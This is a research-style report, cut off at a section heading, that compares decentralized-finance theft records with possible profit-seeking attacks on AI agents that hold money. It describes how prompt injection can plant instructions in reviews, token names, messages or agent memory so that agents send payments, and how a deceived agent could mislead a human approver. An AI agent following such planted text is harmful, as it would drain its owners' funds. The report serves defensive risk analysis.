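# Profit-seeking attacks on AI agents that hold money: lessons from decentralized finance thefts

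## Decentralized finance and AI agents that hold money

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, mainly lending and trading, that programs on public blockchains provide without a bank or broker. Thieves have attacked these programs since about 2020. Because the blockchains are public, outsiders can often work out how much a thief took, which flaw made the theft possible, whether specialists had reviewed the code beforehand and how much of the money was recovered. More recently, AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, have also begun to hold money, and a stranger who can mislead an agent may be able to profit. The DeFi record could help predict how attacks on agents will develop and which defences will be worth their cost, provided that the two kinds of system are similar in relevant ways.

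### How DeFi works

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with a procedure for agreeing on each new entry. An account on it is an address, a string of characters with no name attached. Anyone who knows the matching private key, a secret number, can authorize transfers from that address. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that nobody can alter or reverse a transaction once the network has accepted it. A blockchain has no equivalent of a bank that can undo a mistaken transfer or freeze an account. However, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can identify their customers, and the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens that track the price of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze tokens at a given address.

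A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Anyone can call its functions, and in most cases nobody, including the author, can change its code after launch. A DeFi protocol is a financial service made of one or more smart contracts, together with the team or token holders who govern it. In a typical lending protocol, some users deposit assets, others borrow them against collateral, and the contract allows the collateral to be sold if its price falls too far. The total value locked in a protocol is the market value of everything users have deposited there, so it is a rough measure of how much a thief could steal.

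Oracles, flash loans and bridges also come up often in accounts of DeFi thefts. A smart contract cannot directly access anything outside its blockchain, so it relies on an oracle, which *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes as a supplier of external data such as price feeds. If the oracle delivers a wrong price, the contract lends or sells at that price. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Otherwise, the whole transaction has no effect. Flash loans let a person with little capital briefly use a very large sum. A bridge lets users move assets from one blockchain to another, often by locking the original in a contract on the first chain while a substitute circulates on the second, so large deposits can accumulate in one place.

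### What counts as an asset-holding agent

An asset-holding agent is an AI system that can spend from a wallet, account or payment credential without a person approving each transaction. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this area, sets four conditions for software built on one or more language models. The software must keep a persistent state that includes assets or the means of payment, plan and execute transactions independently, do so without human approval of each one, and interact with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges or other agents. This definition excludes chatbots that give financial advice, trading assistants whose users confirm every order, and conventional trading bots, which follow fixed rules without a language model.

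Mao and colleagues then grade agents by how much they do alone:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses data and makes recommendations | Take every action themselves |
| 1, supervised | Executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits | Approve exceptions |
| 2, delegated | Executes a broad range of transactions within a policy | Review from time to time |
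| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or financial operation | Set goals and constraints only |

The survey concentrates on Levels 2 and 3. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less sharp than it appears in the table, since a Level 1 agent with a small allowance for one kind of purchase also spends without needing approval for each purchase and could meet all four conditions. For theft, the levels are perhaps most useful as a guide to how much a deceived agent could lose before a person checks the account.

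### How agents get spending power

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a private key. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, allows this, though Mao and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent may instead have only delegated authority to sign. Romandini and colleagues write that agents working on blockchains often need access to their users' private keys. Anyone who extracts the key, or gets the agent to misuse it, can take everything in the account.

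In delegated signing, a wallet provider or a smart contract holds the key, and the agent requests signatures within limits the owner sets. *Agent Payments* (Ross, 2026) reports that Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, launched wallets specifically for agents on 11 February 2026. Amazon's cloud business offers a similar service. According to BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain infrastructure company, agents there draw stablecoins from a managed wallet that belongs to a specific person, with a spending limit for each session. The limit caps the loss from any one deception.

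An agent can also use a payment credential, such as a card or access to a bank account, to buy through the networks people already use. The agent's owner then gets the card system's fraud controls, along with its fees.

Several new protocols standardize how agents pay. The most widely used is x402, named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid resource, such as a data feed, the server responds with code 402 and a price. The agent then signs an authorization to transfer that amount, usually in the dollar stablecoin USDC. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee. No person reviews the payment between the agent's signature and settlement. Coinbase created x402 in 2025 and has since handed it to a foundation whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, as the Linux Foundation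 (2026) announced in July.

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, now maintains. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 records what a user has authorized in digitally signed "mandates". One mandate covers what the agent may buy and another covers how it may pay. Each starts in an "open" form that sets constraints, such as a budget, and ends in a "closed" form tied to a specific shopping basket and amount. Google says the latest version adds purchases with no human present, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. A merchant or bank can use the mandates to check that a purchase stayed within the user's terms, but they help less if an attacker steers the agent to a bad purchase that those terms allow.

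The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payments company Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, uses the same "402" exchange as x402 and adds sessions. According to the blockchain data company Dune, the agent authorizes a spending limit at the start of a session and then makes a stream of tiny payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each. Visa has contributed a version that runs on cards.

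### How much money agents move and hold

Nobody knows how much money AI agents control. The best-documented case is x402, because its payments are public, but even its monthly figures for 2026 range from about $5,000 to $2.59 billion, depending on what the analyst counts. Agents' card purchases leave no comparable public record.

The most widely circulated figure for x402 is the number of payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted about 1,500 x402 payments up to mid-2025 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, and over 138 million in total by the third quarter of this year. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. But the count is easy to inflate. Facilitators pay the network fees, so a person with many wallets can send payments back and forth among them at almost no cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic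 Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fees for all the x402 payments in its study totaled only about $356,000.

The study traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. It tracked money into and out of each wallet and found that 21% of payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Some of those clusters might belong to companies that run wallets for real customers, so the study gives only a range for independent commerce. At least $187,861 reached a seller that could be named, and at most $20.3 million was not provably artificial.

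Even a genuine x402 payment may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary script can make the same payment. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, tries to separate agents' payments from scripted ones. It starts with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removes self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves $25.6 million. About $1.9 million, or 7.5% of the remainder, passes a lenient test for agent-like behaviour. Roughly $154,000, or 0.6% of the remainder, passes a strict test, which requires a pattern of varied payments over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Hodge also estimates that agents spend between $5,000 and $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test much better than the lenient one. Hodge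 acknowledges that both tests could miss agents that repeatedly buy the same service at the same price.

Other totals differ mostly because they count different payments. Visa, working with the data company Artemis, counts $15.0 million through x402 up to 21 April 2026, excluding test payments and wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity. It adds about $25,000 for MPP's first few weeks. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, cites an estimate of $73 million for the year to April. The $2.59 billion figure, from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), covers every payment in August that used the same kind of signature as x402. One bridge contract accounts for 88% of that total, and Bitquery attributes almost none of it to agents.

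The trend is unclear too. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402 volume fell 93% during 2026. This is compatible with the Chainalysis figures, which are cumulative and so cannot fall.

Agents' balances are a better guide than their payments to how attractive they are to thieves, who can take only what an agent holds or can draw on at the time. There is very little evidence on balances. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an online tracker, lists about $927,000 in blockchain vaults that their operators declare to be software-run or keep on venues built for that purpose. It lists a further $4.49 billion in vaults where it observed automated transactions with no such declaration. Automation need not involve a language model, so the larger figure may be a poor measure of what AI agents hold. Chainalysis's data on x402 wallets suggest small allowances, since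 about two-thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour of receiving funds, and around 90% of the active wallets it examined receive another deposit within 30 days. Some agents have held far more, and their wallets would matter more than the average to a thief looking for one good target. Marino and Juels describe one agent that promoted a joke token in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million, and another that accidentally sent away tokens worth $450,000 when trying to give a $100 tip.

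### Prompt injection

A language model receives its owner's request, its standing instructions and whatever it reads along the way as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in something the model will read, so that the model follows them. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to summarize a hotel's reviews, one of which asks any AI reading the page to finish with a rhyme about penguins. If the summary ends with such a rhyme, the injection has worked. The reviewer only needs to be able to post text where the assistant might read it, and doesn't need a password or access to the traveller's computer.

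If an agent has a wallet, the same weakness can cause it to send a payment. Mao and colleagues include prompt injection in a wider taxonomy of threats to financial agents. They note that planted text can reach an agent through news, social media posts, token names, transaction notes and messages from other agents. An agent with long-term memory may also store false information and act on it in a later session, after the original text is gone.

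### The comparison

Smart contracts and AI agents can both hold money, take input from strangers and act on it without a human check. If those features made DeFi worth attacking, agents should attract the same sort of attacker once they hold enough money, and defences that worked for DeFi protocols might work for them. But the two systems differ in ways that could make the DeFi record a poor guide to attacks on agents.

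A smart contract's behaviour follows from its code, which attackers can often read and test attacks on before risking anything. Auditors can examine the same code. An AI agent's behaviour comes largely from a trained model, which nobody can read the way they can read code, and the agent may respond differently to the same text on two occasions. This makes attacks less certain to succeed, but it also makes an agent's safety harder to establish.

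An agent's owner can often revoke its access to a wallet or card, or lower its limit, as soon as something looks wrong. This helps most when losses accumulate slowly. It does little when the agent controls a full account with its own key, because one transaction can empty the account.

Card and bank payments can also be reversed, unlike blockchain payments. However, the issuer of USDC, the token used to settle 99.6% of the x402 value in Hodge's data, can freeze stolen tokens if it acts before the thief exchanges them. Card refunds are not guaranteed either. Visa notes that the rules for disputed payments assume purchases at human speed, and that it is unsettled whether the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible when a malicious prompt misleads an agent.

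## Economic models of when an attack pays

A flaw in a smart contract or an AI agent makes theft possible, but a thief who wants money has reason to exploit it only if the expected takings exceed the expected costs. Economists have modelled crime this way since the 1960s, and security researchers later applied the same reasoning to attacks on computers.

### The break-even value

On average, an attack pays when

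*p* × *k* × *V* > *c* + *q* × *F*

*V* is the amount an attacker could take through the flaw, *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds, and *k* is the share of the stolen money that the thief can turn into spendable funds despite freezes, laundering fees and the poor prices that come with selling a large amount of an obscure token. The cost of finding the flaw and carrying out the attack is *c*, the chance of punishment is *q*, and *F* is what the punishment would cost the thief, with any prison term converted into money.

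Dividing both sides by *pk* gives the break-even value, the smallest amount of funds at risk for which the attack covers its expected costs:

break-even value = (*c* + *qF*) / (*pk*)

In an example with invented numbers, an attack costs $5,000 and has a 30% chance of success. The thief can cash out 60% of the takings and faces a 5% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000. The expected punishment is $10,000, so the total expected cost is $15,000. The thief expects to keep 18 cents of each dollar at risk (30% × 60%), so the attack breaks even when about $83,000 is at risk ($15,000 / 0.18).

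If better tools cut the cost of the attack to $500, the break-even value falls only to about $58,000. Expected punishment now makes up 95% of the thief's costs, and even a free attack would not pay below about $56,000. The picture changes if the thief has no reason to fear punishment:

| Expected punishment | Break-even value if the attack costs $5,000 | Break-even value if the attack costs $500 |
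|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | about $83,000 | about $58,000 |
| None | about $28,000 | about $2,800 |

Without punishment, cutting the cost of an attack tenfold also cuts the break-even value tenfold, making many small targets worth attacking. The effect of cheaper attack tools therefore depends heavily on how likely thieves are to be caught. Halving either *p* or *k* doubles the break-even value in every case.

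*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same condition without the punishment term and rearranges it to find what share of attacks a defence must block. If an attack costs *c* and brings in *b* when it succeeds, attacking stops paying once the defence blocks at least 1 − *c*/*b* of attacks. If a thief can cash out 60% of the $100,000 at risk, *b* is $60,000. The defence then has to block about 92% of attacks that cost $5,000 each, but more than 99% of attacks that cost $500. This is a demanding standard for defences against prompt injection, because planting text where an agent might read it can cost very little.

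### Where the reasoning comes from

The economist Gary Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. The cost *c* should therefore include whatever the thief gives up by stealing, such as a reward for reporting the flaw.

Offenders in Becker's model weigh utility, but the inequality above uses money, so it assumes a thief who is indifferent to risk. Such a thief would find a 5% chance of losing $200,000 as bad as a 50% chance of losing $20,000. Becker showed that the likelier, smaller penalty is the stronger deterrent for people who like risk and the weaker one for people who dislike it. People with experience of the courts commonly said that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like risk. If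 people who steal cryptocurrency also like risk, a few more arrests would deter them more than longer sentences would.

*How Much Security Is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) contains the model closest to the inequality used here. It considers a thief who finds an unreported flaw in a widely used product and robs one customer after another until someone discovers the method. The expected profit from each theft is the expected loot minus the expected fine. The flaw's total value to the thief is that profit divided by *d*, the chance that any one theft exposes the flaw. Looking for the flaw is worthwhile only if this value exceeds the cost of finding it. If *d* is 10%, the thief can expect ten thefts, so a $5,000 search costs $500 per theft. In the example above, reusing the attack would therefore lower the break-even value as much as cutting the attack's cost tenfold.

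This could matter more for agents than for DeFi protocols. A theft from a protocol is immediately visible on the blockchain, so the owners of similar code have a chance to react. Agents built on the same model may share a weakness, and a text that deceives one of them might deceive many others at almost no extra cost. A thief with no fear of punishment who could spread a $5,000 attack over 1,000 similar agents would break even at about $28 per agent, with the other invented numbers unchanged. However, Schechter and Smith point out that mass attacks are easier to notice and can't be tailored to each victim.

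### Why most weaknesses go unattacked

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm despite poor security. They cite surveys in which 90% of people reused passwords and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year. If security were only as good as its weakest link, a common view at the time, there would be far more victims.

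Florêncio and Herley argue that an attack has to pay on average across everyone the attacker tries, including those on whom it fails. In their example, 1% of users have their dog's name as their banking password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account per million users. They then suppose that 100 attackers have the same idea. All of them succeed on the same accounts and have to share the proceeds, so if the account holds $100, each can expect about $1 for trying a million people. The user with the bad password is safe because too few others have made the same mistake.

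They also include the chance that a bank stops a fraudulent transfer after the attacker has got in, which has much the same effect as a low *k*. They take the price of stolen banking credentials, which sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances, as a sign that cashing out was hard.

The argument depends on attackers not knowing in advance which victims are worth the effort. That is a reasonable assumption for email users but a poor one for DeFi, where anyone can look up how much a contract holds and often read its code. A thief can go straight to the richest contract, so its owner gets no protection from other contracts being poor or well defended. Agents are somewhere in between, because the balance of a blockchain wallet is public but a thief may not know which agent controls it or how easily that agent can be deceived.

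An attacker who must spend effort on each victim has to be selective. Herley points out in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that when a few people hold most of the wealth, such an attacker ignores almost everyone. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have mostly left small programs alone. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to change this by making it cheap to find easy flaws in obscure programs.

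At the time they thought models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws, which is no longer a safe assumption. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model flagged thousands of previously unknown candidate vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The paper describes how models cut the cost of reading unfamiliar code, forming hypotheses about it and searching many targets at once. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so a fall in *c* may come with a fall in *p*. Later experiments have measured the cost of AI-driven attacks on smart contracts.

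### A test on 23,327 smart contracts

Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, checked how often thieves exploit the flaws that researchers find. They collected 23,327 contracts that six academic projects had flagged as vulnerable on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts. They then replayed more than 20 million transactions, up to mid-2020, to look for signs that someone had triggered a flaw. At most 463 contracts (1.98%) showed such signs. These cases involved at most 8,487 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $1.7 million. That was 0.27% of the roughly 3.1 million ether in the flagged contracts.

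Even these small figures probably overstate theft. About 5,880 of the 8,487 ether came from a single contract whose own developers had attacked it to confirm the flaw. But the dataset excludes the two most famous failures of the period: the theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and the Parity wallet bug, which froze $280 million.

Two explanations for the low rate follow from the inequality, and both seem to be right. First, only about 2,000 of the flagged contracts held any ether, and most of those held less than one ether, worth about $200. The other 21,000 or so held none, so *V* was zero and no attack on their ether could pay. Perez and Livshits measured these balances after any thefts, but theft cannot explain why so many contracts were empty, because at most 463 were exploited.

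Second, the contracts that held a lot of money were mostly not exploitable. The top ten held about 95% of the ether. Perez and Livshits managed to inspect five of the six largest by hand and found none that an outsider could have robbed through the reported flaws, so *p* was close to zero for these contracts. Several were wallets that need approval from multiple owners, so an attacker would have had to be one of the owners.

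This makes the study a weaker test of the economic model than it first appears, because we would expect thieves to leave empty contracts and secure contracts alone even without the model. A better test would be whether, among exploitable contracts that held money, thieves took the larger sums and left the smaller ones.

Later work confirms that many of the flags were false alarms. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reports that attempts to write a working exploit failed for 52 of 143 contracts in a standard collection of vulnerable code. In *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited*, researchers examined 4,364 flagged contracts and judged 75% of them unexploitable. Of the remaining 1,080 or so, only 66 (6%) were exploited. False alarms cannot explain why the other exploitable contracts were not attacked, but low balances or unnoticed flaws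 might.

Timing also affects whether an attack pays. Perez and Livshits's data include 48 identical contracts whose peak balances totaled 4,867 ether, and anyone could have taken the money with one simple transaction. Nobody did, apparently because the owner usually moved the funds out within a minute. Agents may be protected in the same way if their wallets receive money just before they spend it.

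Bitcoin "brain wallets" come close to the opposite extreme, where an attack costs almost nothing and thieves have little fear of punishment. The owner of a brain wallet derives its private key from a password, so anyone who guesses the password can take the money. Vasek, Bonneau and colleagues, in *The Bitcoin Brain Drain* (2016), tried about 300 billion passwords and found 884 of these wallets, worth about $100,000 in total. They averaged only about $113 each, yet thieves had emptied all but 21 of them, according to SecurityWeek. Most were empty within 24 hours, and those holding at least $100 were emptied sooner. The researchers could only find wallets with guessable passwords, so *p* was close to one for every wallet in the sample. With that caveat, the result matches the model's prediction that small balances are not safe when *c* and *qF* are both tiny.

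Some evidence from DeFi also suggests that more money attracts more theft. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, found that monthly incidents and losses on two major blockchains rose along with total value locked between 2018 and 2022. But the number of protocols also grew, so thieves may simply have had more flaws to exploit.

### What the model leaves out

The model applies to attackers who steal for money and estimate their chances correctly. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers driven by curiosity, ideology or espionage, and Florêncio and Herley exclude those driven by revenge or the desire for fame. A thrill-seeker may attack a target worth well below the break-even value because the money is only part of the reward.

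Thieves who work for a government are a more serious omission, because they can be skilled and well funded. They have little reason to fear arrest at home, so *qF* may be close to zero, and the state pays for their salaries and equipment. The inequality still applies, with these lower costs, if the government wants the money, but an attack meant to cause disruption can be worthwhile even at a loss.

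Moral restraint, by contrast, keeps many people from committing thefts they could profit from. Becker allows for this by including a person's willingness to break the law among the causes of crime. A flaw may therefore go unused because the people who found it were honest, which makes it harder to infer the break-even value from thefts that did not happen.

Attackers can also misjudge *p*, *k* and *q*, and in Becker's approach their decisions depend on what they believe these values to be. Outsiders know little about those beliefs. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study how attackers choose their tools, wrote that the factors behind their economic decisions were still unclear and unquantified. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise treats attackers' objectives, their costs and the abilities they gain from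 AI as unknown. People who overestimate their chances are more likely to try, so they are probably overrepresented among attackers. A protocol or an agent could therefore face many attacks that lose money for the attackers on average, and some of those attacks will still succeed.

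## Loss records: what was stolen from DeFi and how

Security companies and researchers keep lists of cryptocurrency thefts, usually with a date, an estimated loss and a cause for each. The lists leave out most failed attacks, so nobody can use them to estimate *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. They are more useful for learning how much money successful thieves could reach and what kind of weakness let them take it.

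### Losses by cause

Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, studied 218 thefts between January 2022 and 27 March 2026, with total losses of about $7.76 billion. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, took the incidents from the archive of rekt.news, a site that reports on major thefts. The study excludes "rug pulls", in which a project's founders run off with investors' money. These were the eight costliest causes:

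| Cause | What happens | Thefts | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-key compromise | A thief obtains the keys to an account | 45 | $1,894 million | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | A thief deceives people who can approve transactions | 12 | $1,511 million | 19.5% |
| Access control | A contract lets outsiders use functions meant for its managers | 30 | $994 million | 12.8% |
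| Oracle or price manipulation | A contract acts on a false price | 43 | $666 million | 8.6% |
| Bridge exploit | A bridge releases assets it should have kept | 4 | $593 million | 7.6% |
| Signature or replay attack | A contract accepts a forged or reused approval | 2 | $516 million | 6.6% |
| Logic error | A contract's rules allow something its authors did not intend | 37 | $298 million | 3.8% |
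| Arithmetic error | A contract calculates an amount wrongly | 7 | $288 million | 3.7% |

Stolen keys and deceived people account for about 44% of the losses but only 26% of the thefts.

The eight largest thefts made up 50.6% of losses and the twenty largest 71.4%, so the average loss is a poor guide to the typical theft. The average loss from phishing and social engineering was about $126 million, but the median was $6.5 million. One theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounts for nearly all of that category's total.

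Bridges and centralized exchanges (companies that hold customers' cryptocurrency and trade it for them) suffered 21% of the thefts but about 60% of the losses. Lending protocols had more thefts than either but less than 10% of the losses. This roughly fits the break-even model, since the large deposits held by bridges and exchanges can justify a long and expensive attack. About $2.3 billion of Beyer's total came from exchanges, so it is not a total for DeFi alone.

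The shares by cause are only approximate, though they are given to a tenth of a percent. Ronin, a bridge, lost $624 million in March 2022 after thieves obtained the keys of five of the nine validators who approved its transfers. Beyer describes this as a key theft, but counts only $502 million for all 2022 thefts that involved keys, deceived people, compromised suppliers or captured votes. Ronin must therefore be in another category, most likely access control. If so, moving it to private keys would raise that category's share from 24.4% to about 32% and cut access control's from 12.8% to about 5%.

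### The fall in DeFi losses after 2022

The trend for DeFi protocols alone was more encouraging, at least through the end of 2025. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* covers 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025 listed in the public database DefiLlama, and excludes exchanges and most frauds. Annual losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. The median loss fell from $6 million to $1.5 million between 2022 and 2025.

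Almost all of the decline in total losses came from bridges. Nine bridge thefts took $1.9 billion in 2022, or 73% of that year's DeFi losses, while bridges made up 3% of losses in 2025. Excluding bridges, DeFi protocols lost about $710 million in 2022 and $660 million in 2025, a drop of 7%. Deposits grew over the same period, according to Immunefi, so the average dollar in DeFi would have become somewhat safer even if losses had stayed constant.

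The median may have fallen because protocols became harder to rob of large sums. But the number of incidents also rose, and attackers may have added many small protocols to their targets, which would lower the median without making any protocol safer. Cheaper attacks would make more small protocols worth robbing by lowering the amount an attacker must steal to break even.

The decline in flash-loan thefts is better evidence that defences helped than a fall in total losses, because it coincided with the spread of a defence against that kind of attack. Thefts using flash loans accounted for 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 and less than 1% in 2025. Over those years developers built price oracles that are harder to manipulate. Some average prices over time, for example, so that a huge trade within one transaction no longer moves the reported price much.

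Immunefi also credits audits and bug bounties, but it has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells bug bounty programmes and other security services. It did not compare protocols that used such services with similar ones that did not.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for 2025 differ by a factor of five. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports the highest, which comes from Chainalysis. The *2025 Skynet Hack3D* report from CertiK, which audits smart contracts, gives a similar total.

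| Source | Losses in 2025 | Thefts | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Garcia | over $3.4 billion | not given | Cryptocurrency theft generally |
| CertiK | $3.35 billion | 630 | Hacks, scams and phishing |
| Beyer | $2.36 billion | 59 | Major hacks, including those of exchanges |
| Immunefi | $680 million | not given | DeFi protocols |

Most of the difference comes from scope. The Bybit theft accounts for about half of the gap between Immunefi's figure and the two highest figures, and CertiK also counts $723 million from 248 phishing incidents. CertiK lists more than ten times as many thefts as Beyer, whose source focuses on major incidents, so medians from the two datasets are not comparable.

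Trackers differ on whether they subtract money that victims recover. The Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒 (2026) reported that CertiK put losses for October 2026 at about $6.5 billion before deducting frozen and returned funds, and $3.47 billion after.

Trackers also find more thefts after their first count. TRM Labs first counted 75 thefts and $2.1 billion in losses for the first half of 2025, according to *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* (Batycka, 2025). A year later, TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reported 83 thefts and $2.3 billion for the same six months. Counts for the most recent months are therefore probably too low.

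Even when two trackers agree, they may not have counted independently. Immunefi and TRM Labs both report losses of $972 million for the first half of 2026, but rekt.news' *Wrong Attack Surface* points out that Immunefi took the number from TRM Labs.

Nearly all of these organizations sell security services, and they can attract customers either by arguing that their kind of defence has worked, as Immunefi does, or by arguing that the danger is growing and customers need something more. Their figures for the amounts stolen are easier to trust than their explanations, because anyone can check many of the thefts on a blockchain.

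### Thefts in 2026

TRM Labs counted 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, two and a half times as many as a year earlier and the most it has recorded in any six months. Losses fell by more than half, to $972 million, because there was no theft on the scale of the Bybit theft. Two thefts in April, from the DeFi protocols Drift and KelpDAO, took $577 million, or 59% of the total, while the median theft was about $219,000.

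Sources disagree on how much the number of thefts rose. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) lists 344 incidents in the same half-year, against 345 a year before. The total stayed flat mostly because phishing incidents fell from 132 to 63. Other incidents rose by 32%, a clear increase but much smaller than the one TRM Labs found. AI tools may have contributed to the increase, and experiments with automated attacks help to assess whether they did.

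DeFi losses rose again in the first half of the year after their earlier decline. Two DeFi-only counts cited by rekt.news put them at $935 million and $940 million, more than Immunefi recorded for all of 2025. DefiLlama, the database Immunefi used, shows the same reversal. It logged about $746 million in the second quarter alone, according to a news digest published alongside Bitcoin News' *From DeFi to Defcon*.

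Losses across the whole cryptocurrency industry then grew further. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives two estimates for July to September: $1.28 billion from 268 incidents and $1.18 billion from 107. In October, thieves took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, by far the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. That theft brought CertiK's total for the year to about $9.2 billion.

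Losses were much lower in November. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK counted $268.2 million, including $207.6 million from 11 wallet breaches. The security company PeckShield arrived at nearly the same total, and CoinLab (2026) notes that one French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, lost about half of it. Because an exchange and a bank suffered the largest losses of the autumn, the industry's totals for those months are a poor measure of DeFi losses.

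### Balancer: a rounding fault in shared code

Balancer is a decentralized exchange where users put tokens into shared pools, others trade against those pools, and a formula in the smart contract sets the prices. On 3 November 2025, thieves exploited a rounding fault in the price calculations to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

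Smart contracts usually calculate with whole numbers, so they have to round. The standard rule is to round in the protocol's favour, so that any small error costs the trader. Balancer's contracts rounded inconsistently when they converted amounts to a common scale and back. The error was normally worth far less than a cent, but in a pool with little money and particular settings, it could distort prices enough for a trader to profit.

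Balancer and its depositors trusted this arithmetic partly because specialists had reviewed the code so often. But OpenZeppelin had audited versions that predated the fault (Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2025). Trail of Bits reported the fault in October 2021, in a different type of pool, but could not establish whether anyone could exploit it there and recorded its severity as "undetermined". In September 2022 the firm reviewed the type of pool that thieves later robbed, but the mathematical library containing the fault was outside the agreed scope. Trail of Bits has a reputation to protect, although its account does include its own warning, which did not lead to a fix.

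The thieves took so much because many pools used the same code. Balancer had deployed it on several blockchains, and other projects had copied it. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total loss, including losses from the copies, at over $125 million, of which victims reportedly recovered about $45 million. The thieves could rob many pools before anyone had time to react, unlike Schechter and Smith's thief, who robs victims one at a time. The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%* (2026) reports that Immunefi's chief executive, Mitchell Amador, expects more failures of this kind, in which many protocols depend on the same code, signers or suppliers.

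Balancer lacked a safeguard to limit the damage from a flaw nobody had understood. Trail of Bits recommends limits on the rate of withdrawals, delays before large changes take effect, and a way to pause the contract. Balancer paused some newer pools, but according to Crypto Radar News (2025), an anonymous blog, the older ones had no pause function. Trail of Bits also recommends rerunning automated tests as new kinds of theft appear, because thieves had exploited rounding faults in other protocols since 2023 and Balancer's code was by then several years old.

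### Bybit: signers who approved a false screen

Bybit, a centralized exchange, lost between $1.43 billion and $1.5 billion in February 2025, depending on the source. It kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction, so one stolen key would not have been enough to empty it.

The thieves attacked Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. According to OpenZeppelin, they spent more than two weeks inside Safe's systems and then altered the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. The signers trusted the page and approved what Beyer describes as a disguised upgrade of the wallet contract.

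Requiring several approvals protects a wallet only if the signers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a false transaction has a 10% chance of getting past each of three signers. The chance that it gets past all three is 0.1% if they check it independently, but may be close to 10% if they all rely on the same falsified page.

The thieves stole so much from Bybit because a single approval gave them control of a wallet that held more than a billion dollars. The signers had no reliable, separate way to see what they were signing. Among other controls, Trail of Bits recommends a delay before upgrades take effect, which might also have given Bybit time to notice and cancel the thieves' upgrade.

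The Bybit loss is relevant to AI agents because a common safeguard is to have a person approve large payments. If the agent writes the description that the person reads, an attacker who deceives the agent may also be able to deceive the approver. Bybit was not a DeFi protocol, so its loss is not evidence of whether DeFi code is safe.

### KelpDAO: a bridge with a single verifier

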